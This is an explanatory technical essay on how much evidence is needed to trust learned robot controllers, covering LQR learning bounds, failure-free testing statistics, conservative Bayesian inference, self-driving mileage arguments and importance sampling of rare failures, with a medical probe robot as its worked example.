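If a mistake is large enough that e reaches 1, the deviations grow without limit. Mania and colleagues note that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller estimation error for plug-in control than for Dean and colleagues' cautious design. In a simple simulation by Dean and colleagues, plug-in control frequently left the linear system unstable, even with abundant data.

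### What a model adds on its own

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares plug-in control with policy gradient, a model-free method that adjusts the controller in the direction that seems to lower the measured cost. Both learners search among linear controllers, so the difference comes from how they use the data. The comparison covers a special family of problems in which the action can cancel the state at no cost.

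In the limit of many trials, the extra cost of plug-in control is at most of order np/N, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The result for policy gradient depends on its baseline, a quantity that the method subtracts from the measured cost to reduce noise. With 14 state variables, 7 actions and 100 steps per trial, and ignoring constant factors, policy gradient needs at least 7 times as many trials as plug-in control if it uses the best baseline, 1,400 times as many with a common one and nearly 2 million times as many with the simplest. Tu and Recht also assume that the learner knows the two better baselines exactly, which favours the model-free method. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on which model-free method the engineer would otherwise have used.

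Some of this gap may also have closed since. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) cites a newer model-free method that needs about 1/ε samples for an accuracy of ε. The number of samples needed for plug-in control grows at the same rate as ε shrinks, although the two could still differ in how that number depends on the number of state variables.

A model with no built-in knowledge saves much less data. In a tabular problem, the states and actions form a finite list and the model is a table of transition probabilities, with no rule connecting one entry to another. Tu and Recht report that the number of samples needed under the best model-based and model-free guarantees at the time differed by a factor equal to the number of steps per trial, but depended on the number of states and actions in the same way. It was an open question whether that factor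 was a real difference.

The gap becomes enormous when the model encodes which variables affect which. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) constructs problems that last H steps and have H variables, each with four possible values. Each variable's next value depends on only one variable. With 20 variables, a learner must estimate 320 transition probabilities per action and time step if it knows these links, and about 88 trillion if it doesn't.

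The number of trials a model-based learner needs in these problems grows only polynomially with H, while a model-free learner needs on the order of 2^H trials, or about a billion for H = 30. With far fewer trials, the model-free learner has at least a one-in-three chance, on some problem in the family, of producing a controller that falls short of the best by more than half the maximum reward.

The proof uses a definition of "model-free" under which the learner sees a state only through the scores that a set of candidate functions assigns to it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a richer set of functions could get around the result. They also assume that the true dynamics are among the models the learner considers, which they say is a stronger assumption than model-free methods usually make, so an engineer who got one link wrong would not have the guarantee.

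### Learning while the robot works

Some robots continue to learn during use. Regret measures what this costs. It is the total cost over T steps minus what the best linear controller would have cost. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that if A and B are both unknown, the lowest achievable regret grows as

√(p²nT),

apart from logarithmic factors. The extra cost per step therefore falls as 1/√T, and a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many steps.

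The learner can't do better because controlling a system well can provide too little information about it. Suppose the controller always chooses u = −x. The systems 0.9x + 0.5u and 0.8x + 0.4u then both produce 0.4x, so no amount of data from this controller can distinguish them. To learn which one is real, the robot has to deliberately depart from its best guess. Random departures are enough, and more sophisticated ones don't improve the rate. When the robot is working on a patient, however, each departure means pressing harder or more softly than it estimates is best.

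Partial knowledge can remove this need. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (2020) gives a method whose regret grows only as log²T when the learner knows B. Ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 after a million steps, while log²T is about 190. After 10,000 steps the two are close, at 100 and 85. For an arm, B describes how torques accelerate the links, so knowing B roughly means knowing the inertias.

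Knowing A limits regret less reliably than knowing B does. Akbari, Gharesifard and Linder (2022), in *Logarithmic Regret in Adaptive Control of Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator Systems*, report that regret can grow roughly logarithmically when either matrix is the only unknown. But the 2020 paper proves that it can grow as √T even when B is the only unknown. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) reconciles these results by adding a condition for the slower growth when A is known. The best controller must use every actuator independently, so that ordinary operation reveals what each one does.

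### The cost of a wrong equation

The mean squared error of a fitted model is its squared bias plus its variance. The bias comes from the model having the wrong form, and it would remain even with unlimited data. The variance comes from having limited data. For a model with k coefficients fitted to N measurements with noise of standard deviation σ, the variance is about kσ²/N on average over the conditions in the data.

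Take the soft tissue from before, where the true force at a depth of x millimetres is 0.7x + 0.06x² newtons. A team records presses spread evenly between 0 and 5 millimetres, with noise of 0.8 newtons, and fits three models. The spring law has one coefficient, a stiffness. The flexible curve has 20 coefficients and can match the true force. The correct law has the right form and two unknown coefficients. Their typical errors are:

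| Presses | Spring law | Flexible curve | Correct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 N | 0.51 N | 0.16 N |
| 500 | 0.17 N | 0.16 N | 0.051 N |
| 5,000 | 0.17 N | 0.051 N | 0.016 N |
| 50,000 | 0.17 N | 0.016 N | 0.005 N |

Up to about 430 presses, the spring law has a lower average error than the flexible curve, even though the law is wrong, because its bias is smaller than the curve's variance. Beyond that, more data hardly improve the spring law. A team with a small budget might reasonably choose it if they only care about the average error at these depths.

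### States that the data barely cover

The overload limit of 8.8 newtons lies at a depth of 7.6 millimetres, outside the recorded range. The best-fitting spring law predicts 7.0 newtons there. That is 1.8 newtons too low, an error about ten times its typical error at ordinary depths. The flexible curve has no data to constrain it beyond 5 millimetres. The correct law predicts the force at 7.6 millimetres without bias. Its typical error there is 0.39 newtons after 500 presses, and further presses at ordinary depths keep reducing it.

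Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this. If a model with a fixed number of parameters has the right form, an ordinary fit to the old data is as good as any method can be in the new conditions, up to a constant factor. The error is proportional to

Tr(I_new × I_old⁻¹)/N,

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and I_old and I_new measure how much a sample from each set of conditions reveals about the parameters. For the correct law, the trace is 2 at ordinary depths and about 117 at 7.6 millimetres. The same accuracy at the overload depth therefore takes about 58 times as many presses, but none of them has to go that deep.

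All of this depends on the assumed form being correct. Ge and colleagues show that when it is wrong, an ordinary fit is no longer the best choice. Giving more weight to samples that resemble the new conditions can then help, but only if the data contain such samples. A state that comes up once in a million presses has a 95% chance of never appearing in 50,000.

Even a model that could be accurate everywhere may come out of training with a large error in rare states. An error of 1 newton on one press in a million adds as much to the average squared error as an error of 0.001 newtons on every press. A training procedure that minimizes the average has no reason to prefer one to the other. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can happen even with infinite data. Suppose the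 new conditions make some states up to C times as common as they were in training, and the best available model is within ε of the truth everywhere. Ordinary least squares can then have a squared error as large as

Cε².

For a state that occurs once in a million presses, C can be a million, which multiplies the typical error by 1,000. Amortila and colleagues constructed this as a worst case, and most fitted models will do better, but you can't tell which ones from their average error on test data.

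Their remedy compares candidate models only where the predictions differ by more than a set amount, so small improvements everywhere else can't offset a large error in one place. This removes the factor C from the lasting error. But it can't supply missing data. With C at a million, 50,000 presses count for as little as 0.05 of a press in the rare state.

### From average cost to failure probability

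The guarantees for the linear quadratic regulator concern average cost, but a small increase in that average can accompany a much larger increase in failures. In the example where each press carries over part of the last deviation, an estimation error of 0.3 raises the average cost by 10%, which is still close to the best by the standards of learning theory. But the error also widens the distribution of forces, so the chance of exceeding 4.75 standard units rises from 1.0 to 2.9 in a million, and the controller injures almost three times as many patients.

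That calculation assumes that the forces follow a normal distribution. Without this assumption, how much does a guarantee on average cost say about overloads? If the average of x² is at most 1, as it is for the best controller, then the chance that x exceeds 4.75 is at most

1/4.75² ≈ 4.4%.

This is Chebyshev's inequality, and the average alone can't give a bound much below it. For example, a robot that hits 4.75 on just over 4% of presses and stays slightly below target on the rest has an average x² of 1. So even a perfect result from learning theory guarantees only a bound about 44,000 times higher than one in a million. To close that gap, the team has to justify an assumption about the far tail of the forces or collect evidence about the finished controller. How much evidence it needs depends on the failure probability it claims and the confidence level it wants, not on how quickly the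 controller learned.

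## What failure-free trials can show

A team that has finished training can freeze the controller, run it in ordinary use and count the presses without an overload. The value of that count is easy to calculate if every press has the same failure probability p and no press affects another. The chance that n presses in a row are clean is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim a failure probability below p at 95% confidence, the team needs a clean record so long that a controller with failure probability p would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

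n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Claiming a failure rate of one in a million for the probe therefore requires 3.0 million presses without a failure. At 50,000 presses a year, one robot would take 60 years and a hundred robots would take about seven months.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure probability (95% confidence) |
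|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3.0 million | 1 in a million |

Even a perfect score in the usual 10 to 60 trials leaves room for a controller that fails every twentieth time.

A good controller can also fail this test. A controller that overloads on average once in a million presses has a 5% chance of completing 3.0 million presses without an overload. One that overloads once in ten million has a 74% chance, so about a quarter of such controllers would fail the test even though they easily meet the claimed rate.

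The team can plan for one failure instead. It then needs

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 4.7/p, or about 4.7 million presses with at most one overload. The test takes longer, but the controller that is ten times better now passes 92% of the time. The team has to choose between the two plans before it starts. If it aims for 3.0 million clean presses, sees one overload and then extends the test to 4.7 million, a controller at exactly one in a million gets two chances to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and the claim no longer has 95% confidence.

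### Stopping a test early

Sequential tests let a team look at the results after every trial without this penalty. *Beyond Binary Success* presents one for deciding whether a new controller is better than an old one. The two controllers attempt the task in pairs, and each attempt gets a score between 0 and 1. A running product starts at 1, and after each pair the program multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new score − old score).

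The program chooses ξ, a number between 0 and 1, from the earlier results. If the new controller is no better on average, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 20. On existing evaluation data, including more than 4,500 trials on real robots, this method used up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-length tests.

The method saves much less when failures are rare. If each attempt is scored only as a success or a failure and both controllers succeed, their scores are equal and the product doesn't change. A failure by the old controller can at most double the product, so reaching 20 takes at least five failures. If the old controller fails once in 10,000 presses, five failures would take about 50,000 pairs on average. Scoring each press by its peak force would separate the controllers sooner, but it would only show which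 one has the lower average force, which is weak evidence about overloads.

Sequential testing can't reduce the number of clean presses needed to accept a controller either. A rule that accepts after n clean presses will accept a controller with failure probability p at least (1 − p)ⁿ of the time. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, it therefore can't accept before 3.0 million clean presses. Checking results during the test does save time on bad controllers. One that fails once in 1,000 presses has a 95% chance of showing an overload within the first 3,000, and the team can stop testing when it does.

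### Software that must almost never fail

The problem is much older than learned controllers. In 1993, two papers argued that nobody could confirm by testing that a system met the aircraft threshold of one failure in a billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 units running together, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

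One way to shorten the test is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another way is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It can't help much with the probe on real tissue either, because a press takes as long in a test as in use. A simulator could run faster, but testers would have to show that it resembles the real robot.

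Engineers can also try to reach a tiny failure probability by combining two programs. If each fails once in 1,000 tasks, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same task only once in a million. Each program would then need only about 3,000 failure-free tasks. Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the assumption is probably false because some inputs are harder than others, and separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose one press in 100 is hard, and two controllers each overload on 10% of the hard presses and never otherwise. Each fails once in 1,000 presses, but they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

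Littlewood and Strigini also ask how long a system with a clean record is likely to stay clean. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, they find that after a clean period t₀, the chance of a further clean period t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

So a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. After 3.0 million clean presses, a fleet of a hundred robots that makes 5 million presses a year would have about a 38% chance of getting through the next year without an overload. If the overload rate were exactly one in a million, the figure the test supported, that chance would be less than 1%. The formula therefore already gives the robots' clean record considerable weight, though 38% may seem pessimistic after such a test.

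Littlewood and Strigini accept that this way of representing ignorance is debatable, but reply that changing it would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours but needs to believe in a million hours between failures must more or less believe it before testing begins.

Could past projects supply that belief? If a development method has produced n systems that all met their target, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is

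(n + 1)/(n + 2).

If ten out of ten earlier systems succeeded, the estimated probability that the next one will succeed is 92%. Even this estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no accepted measure of similarity between software projects.

They see more promise in designing systems so that no single program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Direct testing could support that figure, since one robot would take about seven months to complete 30,000 presses without a failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

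### How many miles a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

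The required mileage grows quickly once deaths occur. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers. If the cars are 20% safer, a test with an 80% chance of detecting this needs 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Road testing is practical for less severe events. Showing that injuries are no more frequent than with human drivers takes 3.9 million injury-free miles.

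Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. The company reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had on the same streets, or about 3 instead of 50. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Deaths alone can't yet support a similar conclusion, because even if nobody had died, the total would fall short of the 275 million miles needed.

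### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, one of the researchers behind a rival method objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The researcher thinks it would be more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim about its safety.

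Bayesian statistics can answer that question. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and gives more weight to the rates that best predict the observed record. But no engineer can justify a complete distribution, and with few or no failures in the record, the answer depends heavily on the parts the engineer made up.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires an engineer to specify only the part of the prior that they can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a developer is 90% confident that its cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, one hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The developer doesn't specify how the 90% is spread over rates up to this limit, or how the other 10% is spread over higher rates.

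The method then finds the worst prior consistent with this belief, meaning the one that leaves the least confidence after the test. For a clean record, this prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the target, because safer cars would be even more likely to produce a clean record, and the record would then raise confidence more. It puts the other 10% just above the limit that the developer wants to claim, because a car there is unacceptable but hard to detect, while a much worse car would soon have a fatal crash.

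The last step is to update this prior on the test. With belief θ in the target ε, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p after n clean miles is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers, and starts out 90% confident that they meet the target failure rate. A car at the target has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a failure, while a car just above the limit has a 47% chance. A failure-free record over that distance therefore reduces the developer's doubt from 10% to 5%, so the developer reaches 95% confidence with a quarter of the 275 million miles. A developer who starts out only 10% confident in the target would need 476 million miles.

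The same formula gives the other figures below. For the probe, the target is one overload in 100 million presses, and the claim is one in a million.

| Belief in the target before the test | Clean miles for the car | Clean presses for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none | none |

The last row shows how much the prior can reduce the testing required. An engineer who is already 95% sure that the robot meets the target doesn't have to run any trials, and the formula takes no account of where that confidence came from. Two honest teams with the same robot could disagree by a factor of seven about how long to test it.

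Zhao and colleagues propose that the belief should rest mainly on a simple safety subsystem without learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The history of similar systems could then show how often such verification had missed a fault. Zhao and colleagues do not settle how to justify beliefs as strong as self-driving cars would need. Failure-free operation can never support a failure-rate bound below the target ε, because the developer expressed no belief about lower rates.

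A single failure greatly increases the mileage this method requires. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the ordinary calculation requires 1.15 billion miles and the conservative one requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% belief that the cars meet the target. The worst prior now puts that 90% on almost perfect cars, at the lowest death rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible. Such cars would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the cars are not that safe.

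The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that is worst for confidence in a bound can give too optimistic an average failure rate, and vice versa. For the probe, with 90% belief and 0.75 million clean presses, the worst-case probability that the next press fails is about 6 in 100 million. This is far lower than the worst case of about 5% for belief without a test record, because 0.75 million clean presses rule out a robot that fails every time.

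### What counts as a trial

All these calculations assume that trials are independent and that the failure probability stays constant. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real driving may satisfy these assumptions only approximately, and they leave correlated failures to later work.

In a clinic, presses on the same patient are related. Suppose the 3.0 million clean presses consist of 100 presses on each of 30,000 patients, and that a few patients have tissue on which the controller overloads once in ten presses. A hundred presses on such a patient would almost certainly reveal the problem, so the record is effectively a check of 30,000 patients for such tissue. It shows with 95% confidence that at most one patient in 10,000 has it. The overall failure probability could therefore be as high as one in 100,000, ten times the limit suggested by simply counting presses. To lower this bound,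 the team would have to test more patients, because further presses on the same ones add almost nothing.

The operating distribution can also change after the test. If no condition becomes more than C times as common as it was during the test, the failure probability rises by at most a factor of C. In the probe example, one patient in 100 had a higher average force. At a clinic where ten in 100 do, the failure probability rises from 1.9 to 9.8 in a million, which is about a fivefold increase and within the limit of ten. If a condition never occurred during the test, C has no limit, so the failure-free record gives no assurance about that condition.

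Driving data show how much location matters. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study covering about 50 million driverless miles, found that Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reports that its safety held up when it added airports and gained more experience in Atlanta, where the drop in injury crashes was statistically significant. The evidence on the worst crashes in Atlanta is much weaker. Over the 5.4 million miles Waymo drove there, a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo had none, but a typical human driver would also have had a 30% chance of having none.

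### A retrained controller is a new controller

When a team retrains a controller to fix a fault, the record of failure-free trials applies only to the old version. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the new version for a long time without failures. The risk is harder to contain in a neural network because retraining can change every parameter at once, which can alter the controller's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault.

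A long history of improvement doesn't prove that a controller is safe. Developers of self-driving cars publish how often a human driver has to take over, and this rate has generally fallen. Zhao and colleagues argue against using the trend as evidence of safety, partly because drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger. They also note that the rate can fall over time even if some updates made the car worse. If the latest update did so, a forecast based on the trend won't show it until the car fails.

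Improvement also slows as the remaining faults get rarer. In one set of test data from Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th and the 130th failure, but total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

Zhao and colleagues extend the conservative method so that part of the old record can count. The developer states, in addition to the belief about the old version, how confident it is that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old probe controller has completed its 0.75 million clean presses, starting from 90% belief in the target. To claim one in a million for the new controller at 95% confidence, the team then needs:

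| Belief that the new controller is no worse | Clean presses by the new controller |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 0.21 million |
| 95% | 0.79 million |
| 80% | 1.9 million |

At 95% belief, the team needs slightly more presses than the old controller did, and at 80% it needs two and a half times as many. Zhao and colleagues find the same apparent paradox for cars, where 80% belief requires about 170 million new miles after an original test of 69 million. This happens because the method includes no prior belief that the new version meets the target, only the weaker belief that it is no worse than the old one. A team with independent reasons to trust the new controller could therefore do better by assessing it from scratch, although Zhao and colleagues caution against discarding the old record.

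A longer record for the old version doesn't always help. Beyond a certain length, it makes the old version look almost perfect, so the remaining doubt is whether the new one is worse. If the belief that the new version is no worse stays below 100%, the number of new presses required eventually rises as the old record gets longer.

The same calculation applies when an unchanged controller moves to a new hospital where conditions are believed to be no more dangerous. In both cases, the saving depends on being about 99% sure of a comparison that is hard to test. Littlewood and Strigini would accept such an argument only for small changes to a design whose parts interact in simple and well-understood ways. For learned systems, Zhao and colleagues suggest safety constraints on training, regression tests that repeat situations earlier versions handled correctly, and accelerated simulator runs before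 each release. Regression tests can catch an old fault that has returned. To find new faults that occur once in a million presses, the simulator has to produce dangerous conditions much more often than they occur in a clinic.

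## Importance sampling of rare failures in simulation

Importance sampling lets an engineer simulate dangerous conditions far more often than they occur in use and still estimate the failure probability in ordinary use. For example, half the runs might use unusually stiff tissue. The engineer then counts each overload in those runs as a tiny fraction of a failure, because such tissue is rare. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the simulator and the assumed operating distribution match actual use.

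### Weighting each failure

Write P for the failure probability and p(x) for the probability density of condition x under the operating distribution. With f(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, as before,

P = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx.

The engineer chooses another distribution q, which statisticians call the proposal, that produces dangerous conditions more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

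P = ∫ f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

But the right-hand side is now an average over conditions from q. So the engineer draws N conditions from q, simulates each one and computes

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

If q makes a condition a thousand times as common as it is in use, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every failing condition. How far a single estimate typically strays does depend on q:

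relative error = √((E[f w²]/P² − 1)/N),

where E is the average over conditions from q. The ideal q would be the operating distribution restricted to failures. Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly P, and one run would give the answer. Nobody can build this q without already knowing P, but it gives the search something to aim for.

### The probe example with 540 runs

For the probe, x is the peak force in standard units, p is the standard normal distribution and the limit is 4.75. In plain simulation every weight is 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(NP). Since P is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 10⁸ runs, of which about a hundred fail.

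Now let q be the same bell curve with its mean moved to 4.75. Half of the runs fail, and the weight is

w(x) = exp(−4.75x + 4.75²/2).

A press exactly at the limit counts as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of a failure, and a press one unit above it counts as 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Working out the integral for the average squared weight gives

E[f w²] = exp(4.75²) × (area under the standard bell curve beyond 9.5) ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻¹².

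Dividing by P² gives 6.4, so a 10% error requires (6.4 − 1)/0.1², or about 540 runs. Plain simulation needs about 180,000 times as many.

The mean doesn't have to be exactly right:

| Mean of q | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain simulation) | 100 million |
| 2.75 | 5,800 |
| 3.75 | 1,100 |
| 4.75 | 540 |
| 5.75 | 850 |
| 7.75 | 44,000 |

Moving the mean too far makes almost every run fail, but it also makes the most likely overloads, those just above the limit, rare in the sample. When one appears, its large weight dominates the average. So a high count of simulated failures isn't evidence of a good estimate.

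### Finding q by cross-entropy

The probe calculation is easy because x is a single number and the failure region is known. In a realistic simulator, x may include tissue properties, sensor errors and disturbances at every time step, and nobody knows beforehand which combinations cause an overload.

The cross-entropy method finds q in rounds. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each round simulates conditions drawn from the current q and sets a provisional limit that a fixed share of the runs exceeds. The program then fits a new q to the runs that exceed it, using their weights, and repeats until the provisional limit reaches the real limit.

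Suppose the program fits only the mean of q for the probe, keeps the top 10% of runs and has plenty of runs per round. The first provisional limit is 1.28, which moves the mean to 1.75. The next two limits are 3.04 and 4.60, which move the mean to 3.3 and then 4.8. In the fourth round, more than 10% of runs exceed the real limit of 4.75, so the program uses that limit and the mean settles at 4.95. This q also needs about 540 runs for a 10% error.

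The cross-entropy method is named after the quantity it minimizes, which measures how badly the sampling distribution q matches the distribution of failures. It searches only the family of distributions the engineer chooses. If that family contains only single bell curves, for example, q can't cover two separate failure regions without also covering the space between them.

### Long paths

A closed-loop robot meets a new disturbance at every step, and the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at all its steps. Such products can become wildly uneven. Suppose q shifts the disturbance by 0.3 standard deviations at each of 200 steps where it has no effect on failure. The average squared weight then grows by a factor of

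exp(200 × 0.3²) ≈ 66 million,

and the number of runs needed grows by about as much. A good q has to leave the disturbances alone except where they matter.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* addresses this by letting q depend on the robot's current state. A neural network takes the state and returns the mean and spread of the next disturbance. When the controller's task is to keep a pendulum upright, the network learns to push the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning.

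To train the network, the program keeps a set of simulated runs. For each run in the set, it draws a new run from the current q and replaces the old one with probability min(1, w_new/w_old). The weights give some credit to runs that come close to failing, because otherwise the network would have almost nothing to learn from in the early rounds. The program then adjusts the network to make the runs now in the set more likely, and repeats. The final estimate reuses the runs from all the rounds.

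The paper compares this method with plain simulation and with a cross-entropy method whose q ignores the state. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial and ten trials. The table gives the average error and the spread between trials, both as percentages of the true probability:

| Task | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | State-dependent q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20 steps | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −4 ± 6 |
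| Car at a crosswalk, 100 steps | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | +15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −2 ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 40 steps | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | +30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, 200 steps | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | +39 ± 88 | +63 ± 175 | +6 ± 10 |

The "true" probabilities come from 10 million plain runs and are uncertain by about 4 to 7%, so the average errors in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. Plain simulation would need roughly 12 to 280 times as many runs to match the spreads in that column. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the factor of 180,000 in the probe example, where failures are rarer and the engineer knows where they are.

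A network that rates danger can also guide the sampling. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to rate the danger of 10,000 possible bumps and dips in front of a simulated four-legged robot, then sampled the highly rated ones more often. The original controller failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes, so 120,000 episodes with ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures, whereas the biased episodes produced at least 681.

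They also used importance sampling on a real robot arm, where they could choose the starting scenes and a failed attempt did no harm. To describe how uneven the weights were, they calculated an effective sample size,

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

which equals the number of trials if all the weights are the same. For their 50 trials it was 12.4. Physical trials with chosen conditions can therefore be part of the evidence, but the weighting may use up much of a small budget.

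### Searching a learned space

The outcomes of a simulator often form thin, curved clouds, and a normal distribution that covers such a cloud also covers a lot of empty space. Kruse and colleagues therefore use a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible map between these outcomes and a standard normal distribution. They run the cross-entropy method on the normal side of the map, called the latent space, and then map the samples back.

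| Task | Failure probability | Error of ordinary cross-entropy | Error in latent space | Runs to train the flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.72% | −92% | +46% | 100,000 |
| Racing car in a corner | 0.62% | −96% | −4% | 500,000 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.43% | −100% | −61% | 1 million |

The latent search did better on every task and needed fewer samples (400,000 instead of 900,000 for the F-16), but it was accurate only for the racing car. Part of the error may arise because Kruse and colleagues approximate the failure regions with ellipsoids around known failures. These ellipsoids also include some safe outcomes, which could explain the overestimate for the wheeled robot.

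The training runs are a bigger problem. A million runs of the F-16 contain about 4,300 failures, so counting them would give the failure probability to within about 1.5%. Kruse and colleagues point out that a trained flow can be reused when the definition of failure changes, which might justify the training runs. But for events as rare as the probe's overloads, a million training runs would contain about one failure. The flow would have to extrapolate into the region where failures occur, and the simulator couldn't correct its errors because the search samples only from the flow.

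### Missed failure regions

The most serious weakness of importance sampling is that an estimate can be far too low yet look precise. Suppose the probe also fails when the peak force is more than 4.5 units below average, because it has lost contact with the surface. This happens in 3.4 presses per million, which brings the true failure probability to 4.4 per million. An engineer who doesn't know about this failure still centres q on 4.75. After 540 runs the estimate is about 1.0 per million, with an apparent error of 10%.

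In theory the estimator is still correct on average, because each run that loses contact carries a weight above 10¹⁴, which makes up for all the runs that don't. But this q produces a loss of contact only about once in 10²⁰ runs, so nobody will ever see one.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this example. As the limits move outwards, the number of runs the estimate needs grows exponentially, while the number the engineer would calculate from the observed weights grows only in proportion to the limit.

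In several benchmark cases, repeated trials agreed closely on estimates that were far too low. In the pendulum test, the cross-entropy method found only one of the two directions in which the pendulum can fall. Its estimates were 54% too low, but the ten trials differed by only about 5%. Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the error, because if both falls are equally likely, a trial that finds only one of them gives about half the true value, whichever one it finds. The latent search's estimates on the F-16 were 61% too low, and its 20 trials agreed to within about 0.1 percentage points.

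Arief and colleagues found the same problem in a two-dimensional test, where cross-entropy with a single bell curve underestimated the failure probability by about 50% with an apparent error under 5%. A mixture of two bell curves worked well there, but the engineer has to know that two are enough. In another test, failure meant leaving a five-dimensional ball, so failures were equally likely in every direction. Mixtures of up to 75 bell curves still underestimated the failure probability.

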